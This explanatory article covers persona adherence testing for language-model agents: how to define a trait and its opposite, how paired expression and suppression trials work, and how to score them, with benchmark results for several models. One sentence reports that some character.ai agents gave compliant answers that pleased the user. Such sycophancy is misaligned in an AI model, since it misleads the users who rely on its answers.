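# Persona adherence testing: checking whether language-model agents express or suppress a declared behavioural trait

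## What persona adherence testing measures

Persona adherence testing checks whether a language model behaves like the person described to it. For example, a model might be given a long profile of a shopper, one line of which says the shopper is vegan. When someone in a chat asks about food, the model answers that it is vegan and perhaps explains why. But when the tester has it order dinner from a restaurant's website, it buys a beef lasagna. A tester who wants to learn how a vegan would use the website needs the order to fit the profile, whatever the model says in chat. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of this kind, set on a mock restaurant site. The task instructions never use the word "vegan", and a program checks whether every dish in the submitted order is plant-based.

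### Basic terms

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Software then draws a reply from those probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The system prompt is text that the company or tester places before the user's first message to specify how the model should behave. A persona is a description of a person or character for the model to act out, usually included in the system prompt. It may be as short as "a cowboy" or run to hundreds of entries. An agent is a model connected to something it can act on, such as a browser, so some of its output becomes clicks, keystrokes or purchases.

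A persona agent is a persona combined with a model. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) insist on this pairing in *MatrAIx*, a system for trying out products on simulated users, because the same persona can behave quite differently with a different model.

A trait is one attribute of the persona that ought to be visible in behaviour, such as verbosity, politeness or a vegan diet. Nobody has to settle whether a model really has a personality in order to test for one. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, define traits by input and output alone. Their measure *m* takes a set of exchanges, each consisting of a context *c* and a response *r*, and returns a score:

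*m*(⟨(*c*₀, *r*₀), …, (*c*ₙ, *r*ₙ)⟩) = *s*

For truthfulness, *s* might be the percentage of questions that the model answered truthfully. The smaller the mean squared deviation of its scores from *s* over repeated samples, the more consistently the model shows the trait. Without a consistency requirement, a model that answered at random and had one lucky run would count as truthful. The conclusion also depends on the choice of *m*, because consistent scores on questions about food do not show what the model would order.

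An agent can express a trait consistently without behaving the same way towards every user. Brennan and Cheong (2026) point out in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* that a warm agent should treat a grieving user differently from one who is planning a trip.

Each trait under test has two opposed values, called poles, such as "extensive comments" and "no comments" in computer code. Expression means that the agent's behaviour shows the pole under test when its persona declares that pole. Suppression means that, when the persona declares the opposite pole, the behaviour lacks the pole under test or, by a stricter standard, shows the opposite pole. Researchers have to state which standard they used. *MatrAIx* used the stricter one in its 400-trial probe, counting a success only when the opposite pole appeared.

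Default behaviour is what the model does in the same task with no persona. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. When asked to name a favourite mode of transport, a model without a persona replied that it had no personal preferences, while the same model playing "a cowboy" named his horse. When asked why people brand cattle, the model without a persona answered that brands identify the animals and prove ownership, and the cowboy gave much the same reasons in a drawl, talking about his own calf. Defaults matter because a model that is polite by default will pass any test of a polite persona without using the persona. Testers can detect this only by assigning a persona that declares the opposite trait.

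### Who needs the test

Product testers need persona adherence testing because they draw conclusions about groups. Li and colleagues suggest asking simulated shoppers whether they would still buy a six-pack of soda after a $2 price rise, or watching whether users stay with a chatbot that has given a false answer and then corrected it. Breaking down the results by income or age is useful only if the agents act on the income and age in their personas, and some agents fail even to report their assigned age bracket. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported the bracket in its persona in all 1,000 trials, while GPT 5.5 did so in 16.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.9%. Those two rates are close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, so a breakdown by age from either run would be hard to trust.

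Social scientists who run surveys and experiments on simulated respondents usually compare the totals with those of a real population. Huang and colleagues observe that the totals can be right even when individual responses are wrong, because errors cancel. If ten agents with vegan personas order beef and ten with meat-eating personas order lentils, the share of vegan dinners matches the share of vegan personas, but all twenty orders contradict the agents' personas.

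Makers of game characters and companions offer the character itself as their product. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also lists customer service and interactive entertainment among the uses of role-playing models. Developers of general assistants have a similar worry about whether the character they specified will persist in conversations with users and after the next model update. For example, an assistant meant to be candid may stop being candid once a user objects. Brennan and Cheong propose repeating the same measurements across model versions, as programmers rerun old tests after changing code, to catch unintended changes of character.

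### Realism, competence and obedience

A high adherence rate shows that the persona steers the agent, but not whether real people with the trait behave the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own probe doesn't establish whether simulated users withhold information, push back or give up as people do. In another of their results, agents with the same set of personas were shown a page of subscription plans, and 23.2% chose a paid plan under one model and 93.9% under another. At most one of those figures can be close to the human one, and an adherence rate would not show which.

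Too much adherence may make agents less realistic. *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* describes simulations in which GPT-4 answered personality questionnaires in the role of real individuals. Its answers tracked those people's own scores closely, but they were more consistent with one another and had a neater structure than the people's own answers. Similarly, an agent that never departs from its vegan persona gets a perfect adherence score, but a large group of such agents may be more uniform than a group of real vegans.

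Testing realism requires human data. Li and colleagues propose, but have not yet run, a test that extracts a persona from the first half of a real conversation, simulates the user's next turns and compares them with what the person wrote. Repeating the test with no persona, and with another person's persona, would show how much of any match came from the flow of the conversation alone.

Adherence tests examine which of several workable choices an agent makes on a task that is meant to be easy. Whether the agent can finish the task is a question of competence. In one task from Huang and colleagues, the persona was sceptical of social media and the agent had to pick apps for a new device's home screen. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 handled the interface without trouble but picked photo-sharing and public-feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, which scores lower on the benchmark as a whole, passed by choosing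 an encrypted notes app and a weather app that asked for few permissions. One task is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that an agent can complete a task competently without following its persona.

A model can break persona by showing a skill its character should lack, even if that skill would raise its score on a competence test. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing agents, gives the example of a model that can still write code while playing Socrates. Huang and colleagues call this capability intrusion, and their example is an elementary-school pupil who spontaneously solves formal algebra.

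People also confuse adherence with a third thing, obedience to an explicit command. Instruction-following tests state the wanted behaviour, such as answering briefly or talking like a pirate. A persona states a fact about someone, and the agent has to work out what behaviour follows from it. The vegan diet in the restaurant task is a latent trait, meaning that the persona includes it but the task never mentions it. The agent has to pick it out from hundreds of other attributes and apply it to dinner.

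In practice, the boundary between describing a trait and giving an instruction is blurred. "No comments" in a programmer's profile is almost an order, while "sceptical of social media" leaves the model much more to infer. Some tests also add a command to the persona. Samuel and colleagues, for example, used a system prompt instructing the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". An adherence rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wording of both the persona and the task.

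### History: from interviews to actions

Psychologists often measure personality with scales, which are lists of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Early studies gave language models the same scales. In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) described two problems with using them on role-playing models. The instruction to reply with a number conflicts with the instruction to stay in character, and the number may contradict how the character otherwise behaves. In their example, an agent playing Zhong Li, an elegant character from the video game Genshin Impact, strongly disagrees that he values artistic experiences, but in an interview the same agent talks warmly about art and how it transcends reality.

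Wang and colleagues therefore interviewed the agents. They turned each statement on the scale into an open question and asked each question in a fresh conversation. A second model then converted the answers into points on the scale, or rated a whole dimension of personality at once, much as a clinician would. They compared the results for 32 characters with labels from people who knew those characters, and reported agreement of up to 80.7%. The labels were only high or low on each dimension, and the comparison left out borderline cases, so random guessing would get about half of them right. The project page for *InCharacter* gives an average of 78.9% over 14 scales. It also reports that agents from the commercial service character.ai barely reproduced the characters' personalities and tended to give compliant answers that pleased the user.

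Samuel and colleagues widened the questioning. In PersonaGym, a model reads the persona, picks fitting surroundings from a pool of 150 and writes questions of five kinds:

- Expected Action: what the persona would do in a situation, such as running out of water in a desert.
- Action Justification: why it did something that the question supposes it to have done.
- Linguistic Habits: whether its jargon, syntax and tone suit the persona.
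- Persona Consistency: direct questions about attributes in the description.
- Toxicity Control: provocations on subjects that are sensitive for that persona.

Two other models score each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and the average is the PersonaScore. Ten models answered 10,000 questions while playing 200 personas. In the May 2025 version, their scores ranged from 3.64 to 4.51 and did not closely track general ability. GPT-4.1 and the far smaller Llama-3-8B both scored 4.49. Claude 3 Haiku scored lowest because it often resisted taking on a persona. These models are all old now, but Liao and colleagues still used the benchmark in December 2025 to evaluate a training method.

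PersonaGym has two weaknesses as a test of adherence. The agent only produces text, even when asked about actions, so an agent that describes the right order but would place the wrong one is not penalised. Toxicity Control also rewards civil answers regardless of the persona, so an agent playing an abusive character scores best on it by breaking character.

Brennan and Cheong cite a finding by Han and colleagues (2025) that questionnaire scores fail to predict what models do, and they separate an agent's style (how it sounds) from its stance (what it recommends or refuses). Their characters share the same model, tools and memory configuration, so only the persona text differs. When they asked a skeptical character and an earnest one about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work, the two sounded nothing alike, but both advised a calm, direct conversation and offered almost the same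 script for it. The skeptical character also told the user to document the evidence before going to a manager, which suits its description, but the two differed mostly in voice. The comparison covers only a couple of prompts, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

Testing an agent's advice still measures only what it says. Li and colleagues had agents with opposed personas browse websites and operate desktop software as well as answer questions. Across 2,460 tasks, Huang and colleagues scored mostly the results of agents' actions, such as selected options, submitted orders and saved files.

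### The steps of a test

1. Choose a trait, define its opposite, and write down what behaviour would count as each.
2. Run the task with no persona to learn the default behaviour, then with matched personas that declare each pole.
3. Repeat it in every setting where the agent will work, without naming the trait.
4. Add pressure to abandon the trait, and lengthen the interaction.
5. Judge each trial from the record of what the agent did, by a rule fixed beforehand.
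6. Compute the rates of expression and suppression separately, with their uncertainty.
7. Read the failed trials and look for the cause.

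## Choosing a trait and defining its opposite

A persona describes someone in ordinary words, and a word like "terse" doesn't specify how short a reply has to be. Before running any trials, the tester has to decide which behaviour counts as the trait, where it begins and what counts as its opposite. These decisions can change an adherence rate by tens of percentage points even if the agents behave identically.

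### From a word to a threshold

"Terse" is a good first example because anyone can count words. Huang and colleagues define a terse response as one with at most 20 words. An agent asked how to reset a router might write, "Hold the reset button for ten seconds, then wait for the lights to come back," which passes at 15 words. Human reviewers check whether each numerical cutoff in the benchmark follows from the meaning of the trait, because a program can apply a cutoff without being able to determine whether it is sensible.

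If terseness is defined as a 20-word limit, the tester still has to decide whether the limit applies to each message or to the average, and whether code and quoted text count. An agent that sends four messages of 5 words and one of 80 averages exactly 20 words, but its longest message breaks a per-message limit. A reply of "No" is well under the limit, but if it leaves the user's question unanswered, it is better to record it as a failed task than as a success for terseness.

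The task must also let the agent show either the trait or its opposite. Asking for the capital of France is a poor test of brevity, because almost any persona will give a short answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Why Bother Me Again?*, a benchmark of personal assistants, by building each session around a decision. They checked that every available way of handling the decision was workable and that an observer could tell them apart.

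Some traits have a natural threshold. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the persona is a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and does minimal error handling. The agent has to write a function that reads a temperature log, which may contain malformed lines that give a programmer reason to add blocks for catching errors. A program then checks that the code has no comments, two-space indentation and no such blocks. "No comments" means zero, but for its opposite, "extensive comments", the tester again has to choose a threshold.

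A trait's opposite is easy to define when the trait has two ends. In *MatrAIx*, Li and colleagues describe personas along 1,290 dimensions, each with a fixed list of values. One of these dimensions, risk tolerance, runs from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Diet is harder because the opposite of "vegan" could be "eats everything" or "eats meat at every meal". An agent that eats everything can order a lentil curry without contradicting its persona, so a single order can test only for "eats meat at every meal". Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing each trait with a contrast value and designing the task so that the two values lead to different decisions.

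### "Absent" or "opposite shown"

Suppose the tester defines "terse" as 20 words or fewer and "verbose" as more than 100. A 60-word reply is then neither. If the persona declares verbosity and the tester is checking for terseness, "suppressed" can mean either that the reply is not terse (more than 20 words) or that it is verbose (more than 100).

Suppose a model writes 60 words whatever its persona. When told to suppress terseness, it gets a perfect score if suppression only requires the trait to be absent, even though it has ignored its persona, but scores zero if suppression requires the opposite trait to appear.

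The definition of suppression also affects how often an agent passes by chance. Huang and colleagues' vegan survey has three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two meat dishes, and the agent passes only if all three choices are plant-based. An agent choosing at random passes with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If the same survey were given to agents whose personas eat meat at every meal, random choices would count as suppression 87.5% of the time if it meant choosing at least one meat dish, but 12.5% of the time if it meant choosing meat all three times.

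The right rule depends on what the tester needs. A developer who wants an assistant to stop using emoji only needs them to be absent, but a researcher comparing terse customers with talkative ones needs the talkative ones to talk a lot. However, the stricter rule fails agents that moved in the right direction but did not reach the second cutoff. If testers report how many trials had each of the three outcomes, readers can apply either rule.

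Testers can also replace the two poles with a scale. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) wrote eight customer personas, including an Anxious Inquirer and a Busy Multitasker. They gave each persona a level (none, low, medium or high) on eight features of language, such as message length, hedging and politeness. For each feature, they calculated Kendall's τ_b, which compares the order of the specified levels with the order of the observed rates. It is 1 if the observed rate always rises with the specified level, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions. Unlike a pass-or-fail rule, the score therefore distinguishes a model that ignores the specified levels from one that reverses them.

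Personas can rank in the correct order even when one of them misses its target. If the terse persona is meant to average 20 words but averages 80, and the verbose one averages 200, the order is correct but the terse persona's responses are four times as long as intended.

### Distance from the default

The tester can choose arbitrarily which pole of a trait to call positive. If suppression requires the opposite to appear, suppressing politeness is the same behaviour as expressing rudeness, so relabelling rudeness as the positive pole just swaps the expression and suppression rates. Under the looser rule, which only requires the trait to be absent, relabelling changes the results because a neutral reply suppresses both politeness and rudeness.

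A finding that agents express traits better than they suppress them may therefore reflect how the tester labelled the poles. The distance between each pole and the model's default behaviour is more informative. If a model writes 150 words by default, a verbose persona passes without changing anything, while a terse one has to cut at least 130 words. *Why Bother Me Again?* notes that models favour long responses, and reports that an assistant's default habits remained difficult to override even when the assistant had access to the user's correct preference.

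Defaults also differ between models. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao et al., 2026) collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803 from 80 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore has to depart less from its default than GPT-5.1 does to play a persona who plans everything, and more to play a spontaneous one. Newer models were also more planful than older ones, so a pole that was far from the default last year may be close to it now.

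Zhao and colleagues started with 318 countable features of behaviour and language and kept 79. They dropped features that were unstable within a task, did not carry over between tasks or barely differed between models. The first two checks are useful for choosing a trait, since a behaviour that fluctuates from run to run is poor evidence of a trait. The third is less relevant, because a feature with the same default in all models may still change a lot when a model is given a persona.

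### Style or stance

Style traits, such as tone, emoji use or sentence length, are easy to test because they can show up in almost every reply. Stance traits show up in recommendations, refusals and purchases. Testing them requires a task with a real choice, but they are usually what a product tester needs to know about.

Brennan and Cheong score the two separately, and they hold that a persona which changes only the style has not shown a difference in behaviour. Their framework scores each character on five axes, using a scale with seven points for each:

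- wordy or brief
- working with the user or speaking with authority
- putting safety first or efficiency first
- exploring ideas or staying grounded
- adapting to the situation or staying consistent

Fifteen standard prompts cover six social situations: problem solving, emotional support, explaining concepts, ethical judgment, self-doubt and discouragement, and decision making. Some axes, such as wordy versus brief, have true opposites at their ends, but others don't. An agent can be both safe and efficient, so a middle score on that axis could mean it is both or neither.

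Brennan and Cheong's skeptical and earnest characters, who gave similar advice about a credit-stealing coworker, also gave similar advice about giving honest feedback on a friend's weak novel. Their voices were unmistakably different, but both suggested asking whether the friend wanted feedback or validation, starting with what works and giving specific notes. Both also said that honesty need not be brutal. The skeptical character added that high stakes might call for a harder conversation. The earnest one explained why to begin with strengths and finished by asking about the user's situation. Brennan and Cheong infer that the core of the advice comes from the model both characters share, and that the persona changes the details.

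They present these as case studies, not controlled experiments. They ran each prompt once per character, with all of a character's prompts in one continuous conversation, so earlier answers could affect later ones. The characters also often noticed they were being tested. Skeptical and earnest people might well agree about how to treat a friend's novel, which could also explain the similar advice. A better prompt would force a choice on which the two descriptions clearly conflict.

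Brennan and Cheong designed personas for a research assistant that searches an archive of about 6,900 documents. They realised that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably search it in much the same way, so they rebuilt the personas around what each one looks for and what it passes over. The "network mapper", for example, traces co-authorship and gives low priority to work by a single author. The tester can then compare the lists of documents that the personas retrieve, without judging their tone. Brennan and Cheong describe this measure but give no figures for the overlap.

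There is some evidence that a few adjectives can affect decisions. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) used the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They gave an agent a high or low level of one dimension and had it talk to an agent with no persona. In one task, it played a buyer demanding a full refund. Highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones gave up less than 10% for most of the dialogue. Highly agreeable buyers reached an agreement in 20% of negotiations, and disagreeable buyers never did. All the agreement rates are multiples of ten, which suggests only about ten dialogues per condition.

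The strong wording of the low-agreeableness prompt probably contributed to the gap. The prompt listed "critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile", which describes the opposite of an agreeable person and not just someone who lacks kindness.

### Consistency is not sameness

Brennan and Cheong argue that a warm agent should adapt to its user. They draw on the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, who described a stable personality as a set of "if-then" patterns. If the user is grieving, a warm agent might acknowledge the loss before offering practical help. If the user is planning a trip, it might share their excitement. A test that counted exclamation marks in both conversations would make the agent look inconsistent.

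A persona can also specify different poles of a trait for different situations. *Why Bother Me Again?* uses four simulated users, each with preferences on 14 aspects of how an assistant should behave. In 18 of the 56 user-aspect pairs, the user's preference at work differed from their preference in private life. For example, a user might let the assistant act alone on work tasks but want to approve any message to family.

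If a test allows a persona to adapt to the situation, the tester can explain away almost any failure as adaptation. Han and colleagues found that personas high and low in a trait were easiest to tell apart in small talk and in a cooperative task about rescuing artworks from a fire. The differences were weaker in a refund negotiation and in conversations with someone in distress. They interpret this as human-like adaptation, but the same pattern would appear if difficult situations overrode the persona. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how people with these traits behave in the same situations, a comparison the researchers leave to future work. A tester can at least write down the expected behaviour for each situation before running the trials.

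### How personality, role and style interact

An agent's role and speaking style also affect the impression it makes. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) varied both along with personality. GPT-5.2 played a character with either one Big Five trait set high or no trait specified. The character was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there, and its style was emotional, rational or unspecified. The study had 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations (6 × 3 × 3), or 1,080 per language. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each Big Five trait from 1 to 5 based on the character's lines.

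The researchers report their results as omega squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for. For each trait, they compared dialogues whose prompt declared it with dialogues whose prompt declared no trait. The English results for the three main factors were:

| Trait rated | Declared trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
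| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Whether the agent spoke rationally or emotionally affected how conscientious it seemed far more than a prompt calling it organized and reliable did. For neuroticism, the declared trait outweighed everything else. A likely reason is that the model is calm and agreeable by default, so a prompt for anxiety can change its behaviour more than a prompt for kindness can.

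The factors also affected one another. An emotional style made a conscientious chat partner seem less conscientious, but not a conscientious salesperson or customer. When no style was specified, the salesperson role made all the personalities except the neurotic one look much alike.

No human rated the dialogues, and the ratings measure how the agent came across, not what it decided. The style prompts asked for expression "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible", while the trait prompts only listed adjectives, so part of the gap may come from comparing a strong command with a mild description. Nagao and colleagues also tested only the high end of each trait, so they did not examine suppression. Still, the results give testers a good reason to keep the role and style the same for both poles, because otherwise they may attribute to the trait a difference that the style produced.

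### Overlapping traits

Traits can overlap even without a separate style instruction. Someone who writes formally will usually avoid emoji, so a single change of tone could pass the checks for both traits. Huang and colleagues' reviewers reject combinations such as emoji use, formality and verbosity because of this overlap, and accept combinations such as cooking frequency and shopping habits. The three coding habits also avoid this overlap, because a programmer can indent by two spaces with or without writing comments.

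Real people have overlapping traits, and a tester who uses only independent ones will miss how traits combine. A persona that is both terse and polite has to fit its thanks and its answer into, say, 20 words. The tester can keep the overlapping traits but count them as one piece of evidence, or add personas that have one trait without the other, such as an informal writer who never uses emoji.

### How the persona states the trait

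The tester can write the trait as a command ("reply in at most 20 words") or as a fact about the person ("terse"). Konnelly and colleagues tested customer personas in two versions, one written with adjectives, motives and example phrases, and one that specified how often to use each feature of language. Over 4,103 conversations, personas in the second version followed their specified style more closely and were easier to tell apart for most of the ten models. The effect was strongest for GPT-5 mini and small for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The second version also included rules against the model's usual assistant manner, so the main comparison changed two things at once. The researchers add that following the specification more closely did not always make a customer sound natural.

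Writing the trait as a command can show whether the model is able to produce the behaviour at all. But if the persona states the same number that the scorer checks, the test measures instruction following. Huang and colleagues instead include the trait as one descriptive line among hundreds. This is closer to how simulated users work, but failures are harder to interpret, because the agent may have overlooked the line or may be unable to behave that way. Testing the command first helps to distinguish between these explanations.

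The tester also has to choose how detailed the persona should be. A one-line persona is easy to write and leaves little doubt about which words caused the behaviour, but it contains nothing that competes with the trait. In a full profile, other details may conflict with it, as when a terse person also loves telling long stories. Huang and colleagues choose the trait first, then draw a complete persona that has it from a collection of one million. They use only full profiles, so their results don't show how much the surrounding detail lowers adherence. A tester can estimate that by running the same task with a one-line version and comparing the two adherence rates.

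## The paired test of expression and suppression

Once a trait has two defined poles, the tester can run the same task on two groups of persona agents. The persona descriptions include the pole under test, such as politeness, in the positive arm and its opposite, such as rudeness, in the negative arm. The tester then counts the successes in each arm separately.

Suppose an agent writes politely whatever its persona. With ten polite personas and ten rude ones, it passes all ten trials in the positive arm and none in the negative arm. A tester who ran only the positive arm would report 100% adherence for an agent that never used its persona. Pooling the arms gives 50%, the same rate expected from an agent that follows every persona half the time. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of personas, since the same agent would score 90% if 18 of the 20 personas were polite.

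*The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes a prompt for building paired tests. It instructs a language model to write five pairs of instructions for a trait, 40 questions that might bring the trait out, and a scoring prompt for rating each answer from 0 to 100. In the worked example the trait is "impolite", so the positive instruction calls for rude replies and the opposing one calls for polite and respectful replies.

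### How the MatrAIx probe worked

Li and colleagues ran the paired test on full personas. They chose ten traits that an observer could see in a short record of an agent's work. Seven concern writing style: emoji use, humour, politeness, storytelling, jargon, verbosity and register (formal or colloquial). The other three appear only in code: how much the agent comments, how long its variable names are, and whether it puts a short summary at the top of each function.

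The paired test covered ten traits, each in a survey, a chat, a website and a Linux desktop application. For each of the 40 combinations of trait and setting, five personas declared one pole of the trait and five declared the other. Each persona agent did the task once, for a total of 10 × 4 × (5 + 5) = 400 trials.

For each cell, the researchers selected personas by their value on the tested trait and let all other attributes vary as they do in the wider population of personas. A polite persona might be a retired nurse and a rude one a student, so the arms are matched as groups, not person by person. The tested trait should then be the only systematic difference between the arms. With five personas in each, however, one arm can easily end up with more students or more impatient people than the other. These chance differences should mostly cancel out over 40 cells, but they can distort the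 result of any single cell.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read each trial's record and the persona's declared pole, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent's behaviour showed that pole. No human labelled any of the 400 trials. Suppression required the opposite pole to appear, so a neutral email would fail in both the polite and the rude arm.

The contrasts were easy to see in the survey. One polite persona agent wrote "Might I kindly ask that you resend the document", and a rude one wrote "Hey, you forgot the attachment. Again." Agents whose personas favoured long names used ones like `calculate_average_of_passing_scores`, while their opposites used single letters. A storytelling persona described a storm that left half a lodge in the dark, and its opposite wrote abstract statements about values.

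Li and colleagues call a cell strong if at least four of the five trials succeeded in each arm. An always-polite agent fails this rule because it succeeds in all five trials of one arm and none of the other. An agent that showed the trait or its opposite at random, with equal probability, would get at least four successes in a given arm with probability 6/32 and in both arms about 3.5% of the time, so one or two of 40 cells might look strong by chance.

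### A closer match between personas

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, compared prompts that differed in exactly one attribute value. They gave small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) a short persona, a situation and a choice between answers A and B. For each prompt they calculated the log odds of A:

*z* = log *p*(A) − log *p*(B)

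The effect of the attribute is *z* under one value minus *z* under the other. For example, if a model chooses a gamble with probability 0.8 when the persona tolerates risk and 0.5 when it doesn't, the log odds *z* are 1.39 and 0, and the effect is 1.39. A single answer can't reveal this effect, because the model might have given the same answer under the other value.

A tester who only sees an agent's emails and clicks can't calculate log odds, but can still write each persona twice, once with each pole of the trait, and run both versions. The personas in the two arms then differ only in that trait. However, the edit can create an odd persona, such as a blunt, impatient person who rambles. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Andy Liu and colleagues that models are harder to steer towards personas with statistically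 unlikely combinations of traits. An edited persona might therefore fail because of the combination rather than the trait being tested.

Even a closely matched result may depend on how the tester worded the prompt. Zhou and colleagues looked for patterns in how training had changed the effects of 57 attributes, and checked whether patterns learned with one wording could predict effects under another. In all six pairs of models they tested, patterns learned from the new wording predicted those effects significantly better than the old patterns did, even when the researchers rescaled the old patterns by a common factor. A tester who rewrites the personas should therefore repeat the test.

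### Results for two models

Li and colleagues ran the probe with Claude Opus 4.8 playing the personas, then repeated it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same personas, tasks and judge.

| Successful trials | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Positive arm | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | 154 of 200 (77.0%) |
| Negative arm | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 163 of 200 (81.5%) |
| Survey | 96 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
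| Chat | 92 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Website | 95 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Desktop application | 83 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| All trials | 366 of 400 (91.5%) | 317 of 400 (79.2%) |

For Claude Opus 4.8, 33 of the 40 cells were strong. Nine of ten were strong in each of the survey, chat and website settings, but only six of ten were on the desktop. Half of the model's 34 failures were also on the desktop, where none of the five rude personas behaved rudely and only one of the five personas meant to avoid storytelling avoided it. Storytelling was also hard to suppress in the survey and website settings, where three of the five personas avoided it in each.

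GPT-5.6 Sol had a different weakness. It was supposed to ramble in 20 trials, five in each setting, but never did. Follow-up runs with changed prompts and personas didn't fix this.

Both models did better on code than on prose. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 120 coding trials and in 246 of the 280 trials (88%) that tested the seven writing traits. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of the coding trials and just under three quarters of the writing trials. A tester interested in how simulated customers write should therefore expect lower success rates than the overall ones.

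Some of the ten-point gap between the two models in chat may come from a difference in the agents used. The chat agent's software worked only with Anthropic's models, so the researchers used the website setting's agent for the GPT-5.6 Sol chats. The overall gap remains without the chat trials, with Claude Opus 4.8 succeeding in 274 of 300 trials (91.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 235 of 300 (78.3%).

### The discrimination score

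An agent that does not read its persona can still reach a pooled rate of 50%, so that rate does not necessarily show partial adherence. A better summary would give such an agent zero.

Let *p*₊ be the success rate in the positive arm and *p*₋ the success rate in the negative arm. Suppose for now that every trial shows one pole or the other. An agent that ignores its persona shows the positive pole equally often in both arms, say with probability *b*. Then *p*₊ = *b* and *p*₋ = 1 − *b*, and the two rates add up to 1 whatever *b* is. For an agent that always follows its persona they add up to 2. Subtracting 1 gives the discrimination score:

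*D* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

The always-polite agent scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and an agent that is polite or rude at random scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. An agent that always follows its declared persona scores 1, and one that always does the opposite scores −1. Medical researchers rate diagnostic tests with the same formula, using the share of sick patients who test positive and the share of healthy patients who test negative.

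For the two models in the probe:

- Claude Opus 4.8: 0.925 + 0.905 − 1 = 0.83
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.77 + 0.815 − 1 = 0.585

When the arms are the same size, as here, *D* is twice the pooled rate, minus 1. Both measures then rank the models in the same order, but *D* shows more clearly how far each model is from ignoring its persona. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's 68 successes out of 100 on the website give a *D* of only 0.36. When the arms differ in size, the two measures can differ widely. With 180 polite personas and 20 rude ones, the always-polite agent has a pooled rate of 90% but a *D* of 0.

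Li and colleagues count a neutral reply as a failure in both arms, so an agent that ignores its persona and is always neutral scores 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, the same as one that reverses every persona. To avoid this, the tester can take the share of positive-arm trials that showed the positive pole and subtract the share of negative-arm trials that did. Any agent that ignores its persona then scores 0, but this method requires a record of which failures were neutral. Li and colleagues published only successes and failures. If some of the negative-arm failures were neutral, 0.83 and 0.585 understate how much the personas changed behaviour.

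If the tester has written each persona in two versions, *D* also equals the share of pairs in which both versions succeeded minus the share in which both failed. Pairs with one success count as zero, because an agent that always expresses the trait or always suppresses it would produce the same result. With seven double successes, two single successes and one double failure in ten pairs, *D* is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

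An overall score can hide cells where the persona made no difference. In the desktop politeness cell, Claude Opus 4.8 had no successes in the negative arm, so even a perfect positive arm would give *D* = 0. Its score for desktop storytelling can't exceed 0.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol can't score above 0 for verbosity in any setting. Testers should report both arms' rates next to *D*, because a positive rate of 100% and a negative rate of 83% give the same score as the reverse.

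### Is suppression harder than expression?

Li and colleagues conclude from the Claude Opus 4.8 run that "most of what fails is suppression, not expression". The negative arm did have more failures than the positive arm, 19 compared with 15, but a difference of four trials is weak evidence for a general rule. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two failure rates would be about 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the observed difference of 2 points.

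The difference also comes from very few cells. The desktop politeness and storytelling cells account for nine of the 19 negative-arm failures. Without them, the negative arm fails in 10 of 190 trials (5.3%), while the positive arm fails in 15 of 200 (7.5%). Without the whole desktop setting, the positive arm fails in nine of 150 trials and the negative arm in eight of 150. Removing cells after seeing the results isn't a fair way to estimate a success rate, but it shows that the agents had no general difficulty with suppression.

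Claude Opus 4.8 was never rude on the desktop, but it could be rude in the survey and on the website. In each of those two settings, storytelling was the only cell that wasn't strong, so at least four of the five rude personas must have succeeded.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often at expression (46 failures) than at suppression (37), but this order is also fragile. Verbosity alone accounted for 20 of the 46 expression failures. Without those trials, suppression again looks harder, with 37 failures in 200 trials (18.5%) against 26 in 180 (14.4%) for expression.

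The choice of labels also affects how failures are classified. If Li and colleagues had called terseness the positive pole, GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 failures to ramble would have counted as failures of suppression.

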